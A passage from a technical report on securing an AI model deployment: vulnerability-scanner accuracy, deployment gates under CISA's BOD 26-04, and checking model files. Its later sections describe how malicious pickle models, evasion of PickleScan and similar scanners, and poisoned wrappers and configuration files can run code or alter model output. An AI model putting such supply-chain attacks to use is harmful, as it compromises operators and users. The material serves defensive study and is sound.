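In most of these false positives, the scanners matched the version correctly, but the project did not use the vulnerable code. One Ruby project contained version 3.0.1 of `activesupport`, a large general-purpose library. The scanners reported ten vulnerabilities in the library, nearly all involving attacks through web requests. The project used only a small, unrelated part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

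Call analysis can remove many such findings automatically. It traces which functions the application calls and discards a finding if the vulnerable function isn't among them. In the sample of 113, this left 42 findings, including all nine real ones. Zhou and colleagues state that it removed 61.9% of the false positives, but by their counts it removed 71 out of 104, or 68%. The fact that it kept all nine real findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had also traced function references to decide which findings were real.

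Call analysis requires a list of the vulnerable functions, but most advisories name them only in prose, if at all. The database for the Go programming language is an exception, so the team automated the method for 12 Go projects, which cut the number of findings from 121 to 31. The test checked whether the vulnerable functions were present in the compiled program, so some of the remaining 31 may still be impossible to trigger.

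Simple call analysis could discard a real finding such as the LiteLLM flaw. The web framework runs the two vulnerable functions when a request arrives at their address, so an analysis that followed only direct calls between functions might find no caller and mark the flaw as unreachable. To avoid this, the tool must treat every address the gateway serves as a possible starting point. Code that a program loads or selects while running causes similar errors, and Zhou and colleagues did not test for it.

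### What these rates would mean for the example company

Suppose the example company's first scan returns 250 findings. At the rates that Zhou and colleagues report, 8% of them, or 20, are real and 230 are false. Call analysis removes 61.9% of the false ones, or 142. That leaves the company with 108 findings to examine, of which only 20, or about 18.5%, are real.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

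- The sample's rates apply to an AI system. None of the 16 repositories was a model server or gateway, and all nine real findings came from just four of them. In the four Python projects, 4 of 28 findings were real, and that rate would give the company about 36 real findings instead of 20.
- The company uses its packages about as lightly as the sampled projects did. A gateway runs much of its web framework on every request, so more of its findings may be real.
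- Call analysis removes 61.9% of false findings. At 68%, it would remove 157 and leave 93, of which about 21.5% would be real.
- Call analysis never removes a real finding. If it wrongly discarded one in ten, the company would lose sight of two real flaws.
- Suitable data about vulnerable functions exists for the company's packages. For Python, someone may have to extract much of it by hand.

The company should keep the 142 findings on record with the reason for setting each one aside, because a later change to its code could make any of them reachable.

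### Components that scanners skip

A component that the scanner never checked is harder to notice than a false positive, which at least appears in the report. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven scanners (Bomber, Dependency-Track, dep-scan, Grype, snyk-cli, FOSSA and Vulert) on 16 specially written component lists. In most tests, the list contained a component with a known flaw, and the researchers recorded whether each tool reported the flaw, gave a specific warning or failed silently.

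| How the list identified the vulnerable component | Tools that reported the flaw | Tools that gave a specific warning | Tools that failed silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package URL | 7, two of them only after a correction | 0 | 0 |
| CPE name only | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Package URL without a version | 5, two of them only after a correction | 0 | 2 |
| No identifier | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two tools, Grype and dep-scan, needed a correction. Both ignored the version in the package URL and relied on a separate version field, which is optional in the CycloneDX format. When that field was empty, they skipped the component without a warning. FOSSA displayed components that had only a CPE name but did not check them for vulnerabilities, so users could think the scan covered more components than it did.

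Rosso and colleagues designed the lists to expose unusual cases, so the table does not show how often scanners fail in ordinary use. Some developers have corrected their tools since the tests. Grype's makers, for example, attributed its CPE failures to a bug they have now fixed. However, the same defects occur in real lists. The researchers examined four lists that commercial providers had made for a large European company and found more than 100 components with no identifier.

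The example company's firmware entry has no package URL, so several of the tested scanners would have skipped it silently, even if it had a correct CPE name.

### Testing a scanner with a known vulnerable component

A scan can fail unnoticed at several points. The component list may be empty because the tool could not read its input. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Syft and Trivy both produced empty lists from the standard lock file for JavaScript packages, despite their claimed support for it. The scanner may also skip a component with an incomplete entry, use an outdated copy of its database, or depend on an NVD record that has no product data. All these failures can produce a report with no findings, which looks like a good result.

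The company can detect many of them by adding a component with a known flaw to the list that the scanner reads. Rosso and colleagues used `dicer`, a JavaScript package with the flaw CVE-2022-24434, for this test. Nobody needs to install the package, since the scanner reads only the list.

1. Make a copy of the real bill of materials and add an entry for `dicer`, with a vulnerable version and its package URL.
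2. Add test entries for the other kinds of component in the real list. For firmware, choose a version with a published CVE and identify it by CPE name, as the real entry would.
3. Add LiteLLM 1.83.6 and 1.83.7. The scanner should report CVE-2026-42271 for 1.83.6 only, which checks that it handles the end of the range correctly.
4. Add a component whose flaw became public in the past few days, to check that the database is current.
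5. Run the copy through the same scanner, settings and pipeline as the real list.
6. Search the report for each expected CVE number and its aliases, since some tools show only their own identifier or GitHub's.

If a CVE number is missing but a warning names the component, the company can work around the limitation, for instance by checking that component by hand. If there is no warning, the scanner may be skipping real components of the same kind.

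The company should repeat the test on a schedule and after every scanner update. Repeating it matters most for cloud scanners, because their providers can change them without telling customers. But the planted entries are complete and correct, so the scanner can match them and still miss a badly written real entry. The company should therefore also compare the number of components in its list with the number the scanner looked up, and investigate any difference. If the scanner doesn't report the second number, the company can copy a real entry of each kind, change the version in the copy to one with a known flaw, and check whether the scanner reports the flaw.

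## Deciding whether a finding should block deployment

The example company has 108 findings left after call analysis and can expect about 20 of them to be real. It must decide which findings should stop the release. A deployment gate is a rule that stops a release when a check fails. A gate triggered by any finding would stop almost every release, so the company first needs evidence for ranking the findings.

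### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What an operator can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | How much harm the flaw could do and how difficult the attack is | Whether anyone is exploiting it |
| EPSS score | The estimated chance that attackers will try the flaw somewhere in the next 30 days | Whether they will try it on this company |
| KEV listing | Attackers have exploited the flaw, and a remedy exists | Whether an unlisted flaw is safe |
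| Network exposure | Who can send data to the component | Whether that data gets to the vulnerable code |
| Reachability | Whether the application can execute the vulnerable code | Whether an attacker can trigger it |
| Available fix | Whether an upgrade would remove the flaw | Whether the upgrade breaks something else |
| VEX statement | Whether the supplier considers its product affected | Whether that still holds in the company's own configuration |

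Only the company can supply the evidence on exposure, because no public database describes its network. In the example, every staff application can send requests to LiteLLM, while only LiteLLM can reach vLLM. The web-search tool adds exposure because it returns text from the public internet. Any code that parses its results handles input from strangers, even though no stranger can connect to the server.

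### Why severity alone is a poor filter

Attackers exploit few of the flaws recorded as CVEs. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found the first evidence of attacks on 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share was similar for flaws that researchers found with AI tools (14 of 1,061).

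At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, about 1,400 of the more than 100,000 flaws that Abdullahi counted by mid-November would be exploited. If 40% of the flaws had a high or critical CVSS score, a gate based on those scores would block deployment over about 40,000 of them. Even if those included every exploited flaw, attackers would be using only 3.5% of the flaws that triggered the gate.

The 1.4% is the number of known exploited CVEs divided by the number published. It isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a particular new flaw, because they may still exploit some of the flaws published this year. The ratio also fell mainly because the number of published CVEs grew. The Next Web reports that published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while known exploited ones rose 10%. The people who run Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, never calculate this ratio. They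 point out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of records but not the number of attacks.

A severity gate also lets some dangerous flaws through. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalog, warns that attackers often chain flaws, using a low-scoring one to get in and others to gain more control. A recent example of a dangerous flaw is BadHost, in Starlette, which scored only "medium". Severity is still useful when a company has nothing better. Health-ISAC's *Risk-Based Approach to Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), written for hospitals and other health organisations, describes fixing everything rated high or critical as a good baseline for a new programme.

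### Predicted and observed exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, produces EPSS and publishes new scores daily. The estimate covers the whole internet, so a company's own risk is higher if it exposes the flawed component to everyone and lower if it has disabled the component.

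Many low scores can also add up to a substantial combined risk. Suppose each of 92 findings has an EPSS score of 0.5%. If the flaws were independent, the chance that attackers would try to exploit at least one of them somewhere within 30 days would be 1 − 0.995⁹², or about 37%. The company can postpone these findings, but it should recheck the scores regularly and review any finding whose score climbs sharply.

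A KEV listing is much stronger evidence than a prediction, but it may come late or never. Jacob Baines of VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November 2026. By 4 December, CISA had listed none of them. VulnCheck's own free catalog did include them, so the deployment gate should check both lists.

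Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw depend on which events are used to start and stop the clock. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from a CVE's publication to its listing as exploited, down from 120 days in 2025. The second figure can be much longer because a flaw may be listed well after the first attack. VulnCheck also found that attacks on 23.43% of the exploited flaws had begun on or before the day of publication, before any gate could have had a record to match. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, argues in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that defenders of widely used internet-facing products have less and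 less time to wait for confirmed exploitation.

### What a VEX statement is worth

A VEX statement gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that declares a product "not affected" should give a reason, such as the vulnerable code not being in the product. This can settle a finding quickly, because the supplier knows its own code better than its customers do. But the statement covers the product as the supplier shipped it. If the company switches on an optional feature or adds a plug-in, the reason may no longer hold.

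Some scanners also write their results in a VEX format. These files contain only the tool's matches between component versions and vulnerability databases, without any judgement from the supplier. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, tested how far seven of these tools agree: Trivy, Grype, DepScan, Docker Scout, Snyk, OSV-Scanner and Vexy. They used 48 container images from Docker Hub, a public registry. They picked 32 at random and added the eight with the most vulnerabilities and eight that the registry listed as having none.

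The totals ranged from 191 findings for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan. To compare two tools, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings both tools reported divided by the number at least one reported. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Trivy and Grype were the most similar pair, at 0.694, which is about the score for two lists of 100 findings that share 82. Some pairs scored 0, and so did all seven tools together.

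The tools' statuses varied as much as their findings. For the same images, Trivy marked 9,491 findings as "affected" and Docker Scout marked 1,648. OSV-Scanner and Vexy gave no status. Trivy's direct scans of the images did not agree closely with its scans of component lists it had made from them, scoring 0.551 for agreement.

The best explanation Churakova and colleagues found for the disagreement between tools was the choice of databases. Tools that consulted similar databases gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of the disagreement may be only in naming, since the researchers counted two findings as the same only if both the flaw and the component had matching identifiers. But comparing CVE numbers alone raised the best agreement score only to 0.76. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which tool was right.

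The example company should therefore accept a "not affected" status only if it comes from the supplier, names the exact product version and gives a reason. The researchers recommend running several dissimilar scanners to catch more vulnerabilities, but this also gives the company more false findings to examine.

### The case for strict gates and the case against them

A flaw is usually easiest to fix before release, when no user depends on the system. After release, repairs tend to wait. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials on Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. If most attacks start within a week, that is far too slow. A strict gate also protects engineers from pressure to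 launch on time with a serious flaw, and manufacturers will need something like it to comply with the EU's rule against selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

The main argument against strict gates is that most findings are false. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 8% of their sample, and an earlier study of Java software, cited by Churakova and colleagues, confirmed 34% of 2,505 findings. At either rate, most blocked releases would be blocked unnecessarily. Engineers who see this happen repeatedly stop reading the reports and miss the real findings too, a problem known as alert fatigue. Checking findings also takes considerable time. At half an hour each, the company's 108 findings would take 54 hours. Federal News Network's commentary *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason* (2026) argues that the industry has invested in finding flaws faster but not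 in the capacity to fix them, which leaves teams in permanent triage.

Blocking a release can make a system less safe. For example, an update might fix an exploited flaw in the gateway but still contain an older, minor flaw in another package. Blocking the update because of the minor flaw would leave the exploited one in production. The deployment gate should therefore compare each update with the running release and block it only if it adds a serious flaw. Flaws already in production need repair deadlines, because blocking an update does not remove them.

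A company that installs every new version within hours has little time to test each one and is more likely to install a malicious release like the one attackers published for LiteLLM early in 2026.

These objections apply more to broad gates than to strict ones. A gate with a few well-chosen conditions stops fewer releases, so the company can enforce it without allowing informal workarounds.

### CISA's directive of June 2026

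CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a June 2026 directive that binds civilian federal agencies, sets such conditions for the US government's own systems. It bases each deadline on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control.

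The combinations produce 16 cases. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists them all. The table below shows the document's deadline for each case.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
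| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

The forensic check establishes whether an attacker got in before the fix. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, summarises the steps in CISA's accompanying guidance. Within two hours of a new KEV listing, the agency should determine whether the flaw requires a check. By the end of the first day, it should save the contents of memory, which a restart would erase, and apply the patch. It analyses the evidence on the second day and reports on the third.

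The older directive, BOD 22-01, set deadlines only for KEV flaws, regardless of exposure, automation or impact. An agency normally had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. The new rules are stricter for the worst cases and looser for the rest. They also cover flaws that nobody has yet exploited. An agency must fix an exposed flaw within three days if attackers could automate its exploitation and gain total control, even if the flaw isn't in KEV. The four factors in the new rules don't include CVSS or reachability.

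CISA expects the looser deadlines to free time for urgent fixes. An official told CyberScoop that at one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, thinks three-day deadlines will be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that agencies must meet them by 7 December 2026.

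CISA says that, for every CVE, it publishes the answers to every question except exposure, but Patrick Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage of the automation and impact ratings at only 45.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings, but an operator can easily test his claim on its own findings.

The directive doesn't bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to adopt its approach. The example company can use the grid as a starting point if it is ready to answer the automation and impact questions itself.

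### The directive applied to AI components

Attackers have begun to exploit AI software regularly. VulnCheck lists model-building tools, platforms for scaling workloads, AI gateways, agents and workflow automation among the exploited products. Flaws in LiteLLM, Langflow and Ray are in the KEV catalog.

**LiteLLM.** CVE-2026-42271 gives an attacker total control, and the example company's gateway isn't open to the public. The company therefore has three days and must do a forensic check for intruders if the attack can be automated, or 14 days if it can't. The need for a valid key suggests the longer deadline, but researchers removed that need by combining the flaw with BadHost. CISA rates each CVE separately, so its rating may miss the combination, and the company should choose three days. If the gateway were on the public internet, the three-day deadline and forensic check would apply whether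 or not the attack could be automated.

A second LiteLLM flaw in the catalog, CVE-2026-42208, is an SQL injection that lets an attacker without a valid key insert commands into the database query that checks a caller's key. It doesn't affect the example company because its version, 1.80.0, is older than the faulty code.

Langflow is an open-source tool that developers use to assemble AI agents and workflows on screen. CVE-2025-3248 lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. CISA listed the flaw on 5 May 2025 and gave agencies until 26 May to address it. Under the new grid, an agency with a publicly exposed Langflow server would have three days instead of three weeks, and would also have to check for signs of an earlier break-in.

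Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI workloads over many machines. CVE-2025-62593 affects developers who run Ray on their own computers. A malicious web page, opened in certain browsers, can make Ray run the attacker's code. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on 17 August 2026 with a due date of 20 August. Each catalog entry holds only one date, although the directive's deadline varies with exposure. Ray's developers had fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 in November 2025, so an organisation that updated Ray routinely had nothing left to do when CISA listed it.

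Listing dates don't reveal how quickly attackers moved, because CISA records when it added a flaw and not when the first attack took place.

### The example company's 108 findings

The company sorts its findings into three groups. The first contains two flaws that attackers have exploited, CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM and the Ray flaw. The Ray flaw applies because the container image includes an old version of Ray, which vLLM can use to split a model between servers. The second group contains 14 findings in components that accept data over the network, all with fixes available. The third contains the remaining 92, which either have no fix yet or are in components that don't accept network data.

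| Group | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 exploited in the wild | Block the release. Upgrade LiteLLM to 1.83.7 or later, and remove Ray or upgrade it to 2.52.0 or later. Check any test server that ran the old versions for intruders. | Head of the platform team for the upgrades; head of security for the check | Before release; 3 days for any copy already running |
| 14 exposed, with a fix | Block the first release. Upgrade, rebuild the image and scan it again. | The engineer responsible for each affected service | Before release; 14 days for copies already running, or 3 if an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control |
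| 92 others | Let the release proceed. Record why each finding can wait, and upgrade during routine maintenance. | Platform team | Next scheduled rebuild, and within 60 days if a fix exists |

The deadlines for the 14 are tighter than the directive would require. The directive counts only public exposure, and the company's gateway serves staff. The company treats staff access as exposure because an attacker could reach the gateway with one infected laptop or stolen key.

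The Ray finding may be harmless here, since nobody opens web pages on a GPU server. The company should still block the release until it has dealt with the finding, because proving the attack impossible would take longer than removing a package the deployment may not need. The same reasoning applies to many of the 14 findings. Some are probably false, but one upgrade can clear several without anyone investigating them. If an upgrade breaks the service, the engineer can spend the time checking whether the flaw is real.

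The 92 findings need no individual investigation before release, but the company should move a finding to a higher-priority group as soon as attackers exploit the flaw, a fix appears for an exposed component, or a network change exposes the component. The gate should also stop the release if the scan failed, for example because the scanner missed one of the planted test components.

### When no fix exists

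CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists only flaws that have a remedy, so it omits those without one even if many attackers are exploiting them. The Wiley Rein alert criticises CISA's guidance for not addressing flaws without patches. Local rules can have the same gap. Under the University of Rochester's *Vulnerability Management* policy, the time limit for fixing a flaw starts only once the flaw has been detected and a fix is available.

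For an exposed flaw with no fix, the company can work down this list until the remaining risk is acceptable.

1. Remove the component if the service can run without it.
2. Disable the vulnerable function. If LiteLLM 1.83.7 didn't exist, the company could block requests to the two connection-testing functions and leave the rest of the gateway running.
3. Restrict who can reach the component. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a machine off the public internet can move 76.7% of its CVEs to longer deadlines. The flaws remain, and anyone already inside the network can still reach them.
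4. Reduce what an attacker would gain, for instance by giving the gateway's database account fewer rights and moving model keys to a separate store.
5. If attackers are exploiting the flaw and none of these measures stops the attack, cancel the release or disconnect the running system.

The last step follows the older federal rule, CISA's BOD 22-01, which required an agency that couldn't fix a KEV flaw in time to take the machine off its network. Isolating the machine counted as removal, and CISA granted no waivers.

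The company can't patch the hosted web-search service. The owner of that entry in the bill of materials should ask the provider when it will fix the flaw, and should be able to switch the tool off in the meantime. The model can still answer staff without web search, so disconnecting it does the company little harm.

### Exceptions that expire

Sometimes the company will have a good reason to release a system despite a blocking finding. The University of Michigan's *Vulnerability Remediation* requires a unit that wants an exception to a remediation deadline to submit a form and get approval from the central security office. Requiring outside approval keeps the decision away from the people who most want to launch.

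Approval alone doesn't stop exceptions from piling up. An engineer may tell the scanner to ignore a finding for a week, then change jobs, and the scanner will go on ignoring it for years. Each of the company's exceptions should therefore record:

- the CVE number, the component and its exact version
- the reason, and any measure that reduces the risk in the meantime
- the person who will fix the flaw and the person who approved the delay
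- an expiry date, no more than 30 days away for a flaw that would otherwise block the release

The deployment gate should automatically block the next release once an exception's expiry date has passed. An exception should end early if the component's version changes, a fix appears or attackers begin to exploit the flaw. Renewing an exception should require new approval from someone who has seen how often the team has already postponed the fix.

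## Checking model files before they are loaded

A deployment gate relies on public records of flaws, which seldom cover downloaded model files. Some model files can run an attacker's code on the server while they are being loaded, so the example company has to check its model before vLLM loads it.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models are saved in it. A model in memory is a structure of linked objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers. Pickle saves that structure as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions.

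1. An instruction names a function, and the interpreter imports it from the Python package that contains it.
2. Other instructions supply the values to pass to the function.
3. A further instruction calls the function with those values.
4. The interpreter adds the result to the object it is rebuilding, and continues until it reaches a stop instruction.

An ordinary model file might call a function that turns stored bytes into an array of weights. But the interpreter that reads the file accepts almost any function in any installed package, including those that run system commands, so an attacker can add a few instructions to a working model. The added code runs with all the permissions of the program that opened the file, and the model may then load and answer questions normally.

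Pickle's danger comes from its design, so no patch will remove it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. The paper also found that in March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model. Repositories that offered only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month.

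Makers of large language models have mostly moved to safer formats. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors files, which hold only weights. However, Kellas and colleagues found that people who fine-tune these models sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings, so a repository with safe weights can still contain an unsafe file.

### What each format can execute

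| Format | What the file holds | What can run when a program loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pkl`) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Almost any Python function, unless the loader restricts them |
| Safetensors | Weight values | Nothing from the file, but the model's code must come from somewhere else |
| GGUF | Weights and settings, arranged for fast inference | No known dangerous operations |
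| ONNX | Weights and a graph of calculations | A limited set of mathematical operators, which outside libraries can extend |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Weights and a text description of the layers | Python code inside custom layers, which a "safe mode" is meant to block |

Even a format that holds only data is read by a program that can have ordinary software flaws. Those flaws can receive CVE numbers, so the version scan covers them.

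A model file can be unsafe to load even if it uses a text format. Keras files, for example, describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and the loader turns the names in that description into Python objects. If the loader accepts the wrong names, the file can run code much as a pickle can. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six such flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library.

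The Keras developers fixed the first flaw, CVE-2025-1550, in version 3.9 by limiting which modules a model file could import. The researchers then bypassed this limit by using functions within Keras. They also found that Keras did not apply safe mode, and gave no warning, when it opened files in its older HDF5 format. The developers fixed this in version 3.11.3. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary.

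Users trust safe mode more than its protection warrants. In a small survey, Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who load or share models how comfortable they would be running certain loading scripts. The average score was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on.

### Code and settings beside the weights

A safetensors file contains no description of how to use its weights. A configuration file in the same repository names the model's architecture, and the loading library usually has its own code for that architecture. If it doesn't, the repository may supply the missing Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The safe format of the weights does not protect the server from this code.

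Deployments also use wrappers, which are scripts that build the prompt and format the answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed that an altered wrapper and a matching configuration file can together change what users see without changing the weights. They tested fifteen deployments with harmless changes, such as an inserted banner. In the five main deployments, the change succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases.

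Accuracy tests would probably not have revealed the attack. On a standard sentiment test, for example, the score fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The attack still succeeded 71% to 80% of the time when tools inspected the configuration or the wrapper separately, because each file looks harmless by itself.

When the weights were signed but the wrapper was not, the attack still succeeded 75% to 82% of the time. The signature probably did not cause even that modest drop, because it did not cover the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% partly to how each task displays and reads the output. Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the change as long as the company knows whose signature to expect.

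A program placed between a model and its users can rewrite the model's answers. The company should therefore treat prompt templates and configuration files as components, with their own hashes and entries in the bill of materials.

### How model scanners decide

Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without carrying them out, and differ in how they judge what they find.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, check files against a list of forbidden functions. This method produces few alarms when the list is well chosen, but it misses any dangerous function not on it. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan also has a list of permitted functions, and leaves the user to judge anything on neither list.

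Fickling, an open-source analysis tool, checks a model file against a list of permitted functions and warns about any others. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since PyTorch 2.6, applies a similar list while it opens the file and stops if the file uses anything else. These lists catch unfamiliar attacks but also block harmless models that need unusual functions.

PickleBall analyses the source code of each machine-learning library to list the functions that the library's models legitimately need, then permits only those functions during loading. Preparing a list took a median of 14 seconds. However, an attacker who has altered the library can get a harmful function onto the list.

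SafePickle uses a classifier trained on benign and malicious examples. It counts how often each of pickle's 68 kinds of instruction appears in the file, without using the names of the functions, and compares the proportions with those in the training examples.

ModelTracer opens the file and monitors which requests the file makes to the operating system. This runs the suspect code, so the operator needs an isolated machine.

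The table below compares results on three test sets. For *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) collected 79 malicious and 648 benign files from Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 benign models, and Ohayon's team later reused almost the same set. For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models to get past scanners and added 3,000 popular benign ones. Each cell gives the share of malicious files detected, then the share of benign files wrongly flagged or refused.

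| Tool | SafePickle set | PickleBall set | ShadowPickle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97.5%, 100% | 97.2%, 7.5% | 0%, 0% |
| ModelScan | 100%, 100% | 89.3%, 6.3% | 0%, 0% |
| Fickling | 57.1%, 14.3% | 88.2%, 42.9% | 100%, 94.5% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Not tested | 100%, 37.7% | 68.0%, 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Not tested | 100%, 20.2% | Not tested |
| SafePickle (random forest) | 87.5%, 3.1% | 93.0%, 39.2% | Not tested |
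| ModelTracer | Not tested | 52.4%, 0% | 89.4%, 0% |

The rates depend so heavily on the test set that no tool has a single accuracy figure. The weights-only loader refused 95 benign models in the PickleBall set, all from four libraries used mainly for recognising images and processing speech. The loader refused few benign models in the ShadowPickle set, which consists of popular text-generation models like the one the example company uses.

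False-alarm rates also depend on how researchers count alarms. Ohayon's team reports that ModelScan flagged every benign file in the PickleBall set, whereas Kellas and colleagues report that it flagged 6.3% of nearly the same files. Ohayon's team counted a file as flagged if ModelScan listed any issue, which may explain some of the gap. PickleScan's zero false alarms in the last column also make it look more accurate than it is, because Pradhan's team chose benign models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed.

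SafePickle's results are promising but less certain than they look. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 16 malicious and 130 benign files, so missing one more malicious file would lower the detection rate by about six percentage points. When the researchers applied the classifier to the PickleBall set without retraining it, PickleScan did better on both measures. The classifier flagged all nine of the specially compressed or nested files that defeated older scanners. But Ohayon and colleagues have not released their code, so the example company cannot use the classifier.

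### How malicious files got past PickleScan

Researchers found three classes of failure in 2025, and most of them affect other scanners as well.

**The scanner misreads the file type.** Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle to Hugging Face with different file extensions. PickleScan flagged it under some extensions and reported "not a pickle" under others. Hugging Face also gave two malicious Skops files the overall label "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format.

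*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 ways that five common libraries can open a pickle, often after unpacking an archive or decompressing a file. Every scanner tested in the paper missed 19 of the 22.

A malformed archive or unexpected data can make a scanner stop with an error while the machine-learning library carries on. The library can then run code that the scanner never examined. Liu and colleagues built nine cases to cause such errors, and seven got past all the scanners.

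**The list lacks a function.** Many harmless-looking functions in Python and its popular packages can run code indirectly. Liu's team searched for these functions with automated analysis and a language model and found 133 that an attacker could use. The best scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

The software security company JFrog separately reported three PickleScan flaws in 2025, one in each class, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31. After an earlier disclosure, scanner developers also changed their tools to read every pickle in a file that contains several. A company that runs PickleScan should keep it up to date like any other component. But each fix blocks only a particular way past the scanner, and adding functions to a list of forbidden ones doesn't stop attacks that use a function not yet on the list.

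Results from 2026 confirm that scanners still do not reliably separate malicious models from benign ones. Pradhan's team used the latest version of each scanner, and the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling detected them all but also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 benign ones, so its warnings were almost uninformative. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan flagged samples of two of the three kinds of attack.

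The third kind also got past the weights-only loader, which stopped only 39 of 1,000 such files. This attack works only if the victim installs a tampered software package, typically by following the instructions that accompany the model. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 package lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, so an operator can block the attack with little loss by refusing to install packages on a model's instructions. The other two kinds work only if the victim turns off the weights-only loader, which some legitimate libraries also ask users to do.

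### How flagged models spread

Scanner warnings help only if developers act on them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's name and traced models on Hugging Face that were derived from the flagged ones.

| Where the flagged models appeared | What the researchers found |
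|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), named 21,313 times in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories that name a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 models based on 136 flagged ones; 43 of the 419 are flagged themselves |
| Hosted applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 applications that refer to 657 flagged models |

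One sentiment classifier, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appears in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models and have moved only four of them to safetensors. People who use the fine-tuned models do not automatically see a warning posted on the original model's page.

The researchers then examined how developers load flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, turned each into a graph of how data and decisions flow through the program, and searched for recurring patterns around the model's name. The patterns fell into four groups:

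- The code passes the model's name directly to a loading function.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It sends the name through a function of the developer's own.
- It loads the model only under some condition, such as the absence of a saved copy.

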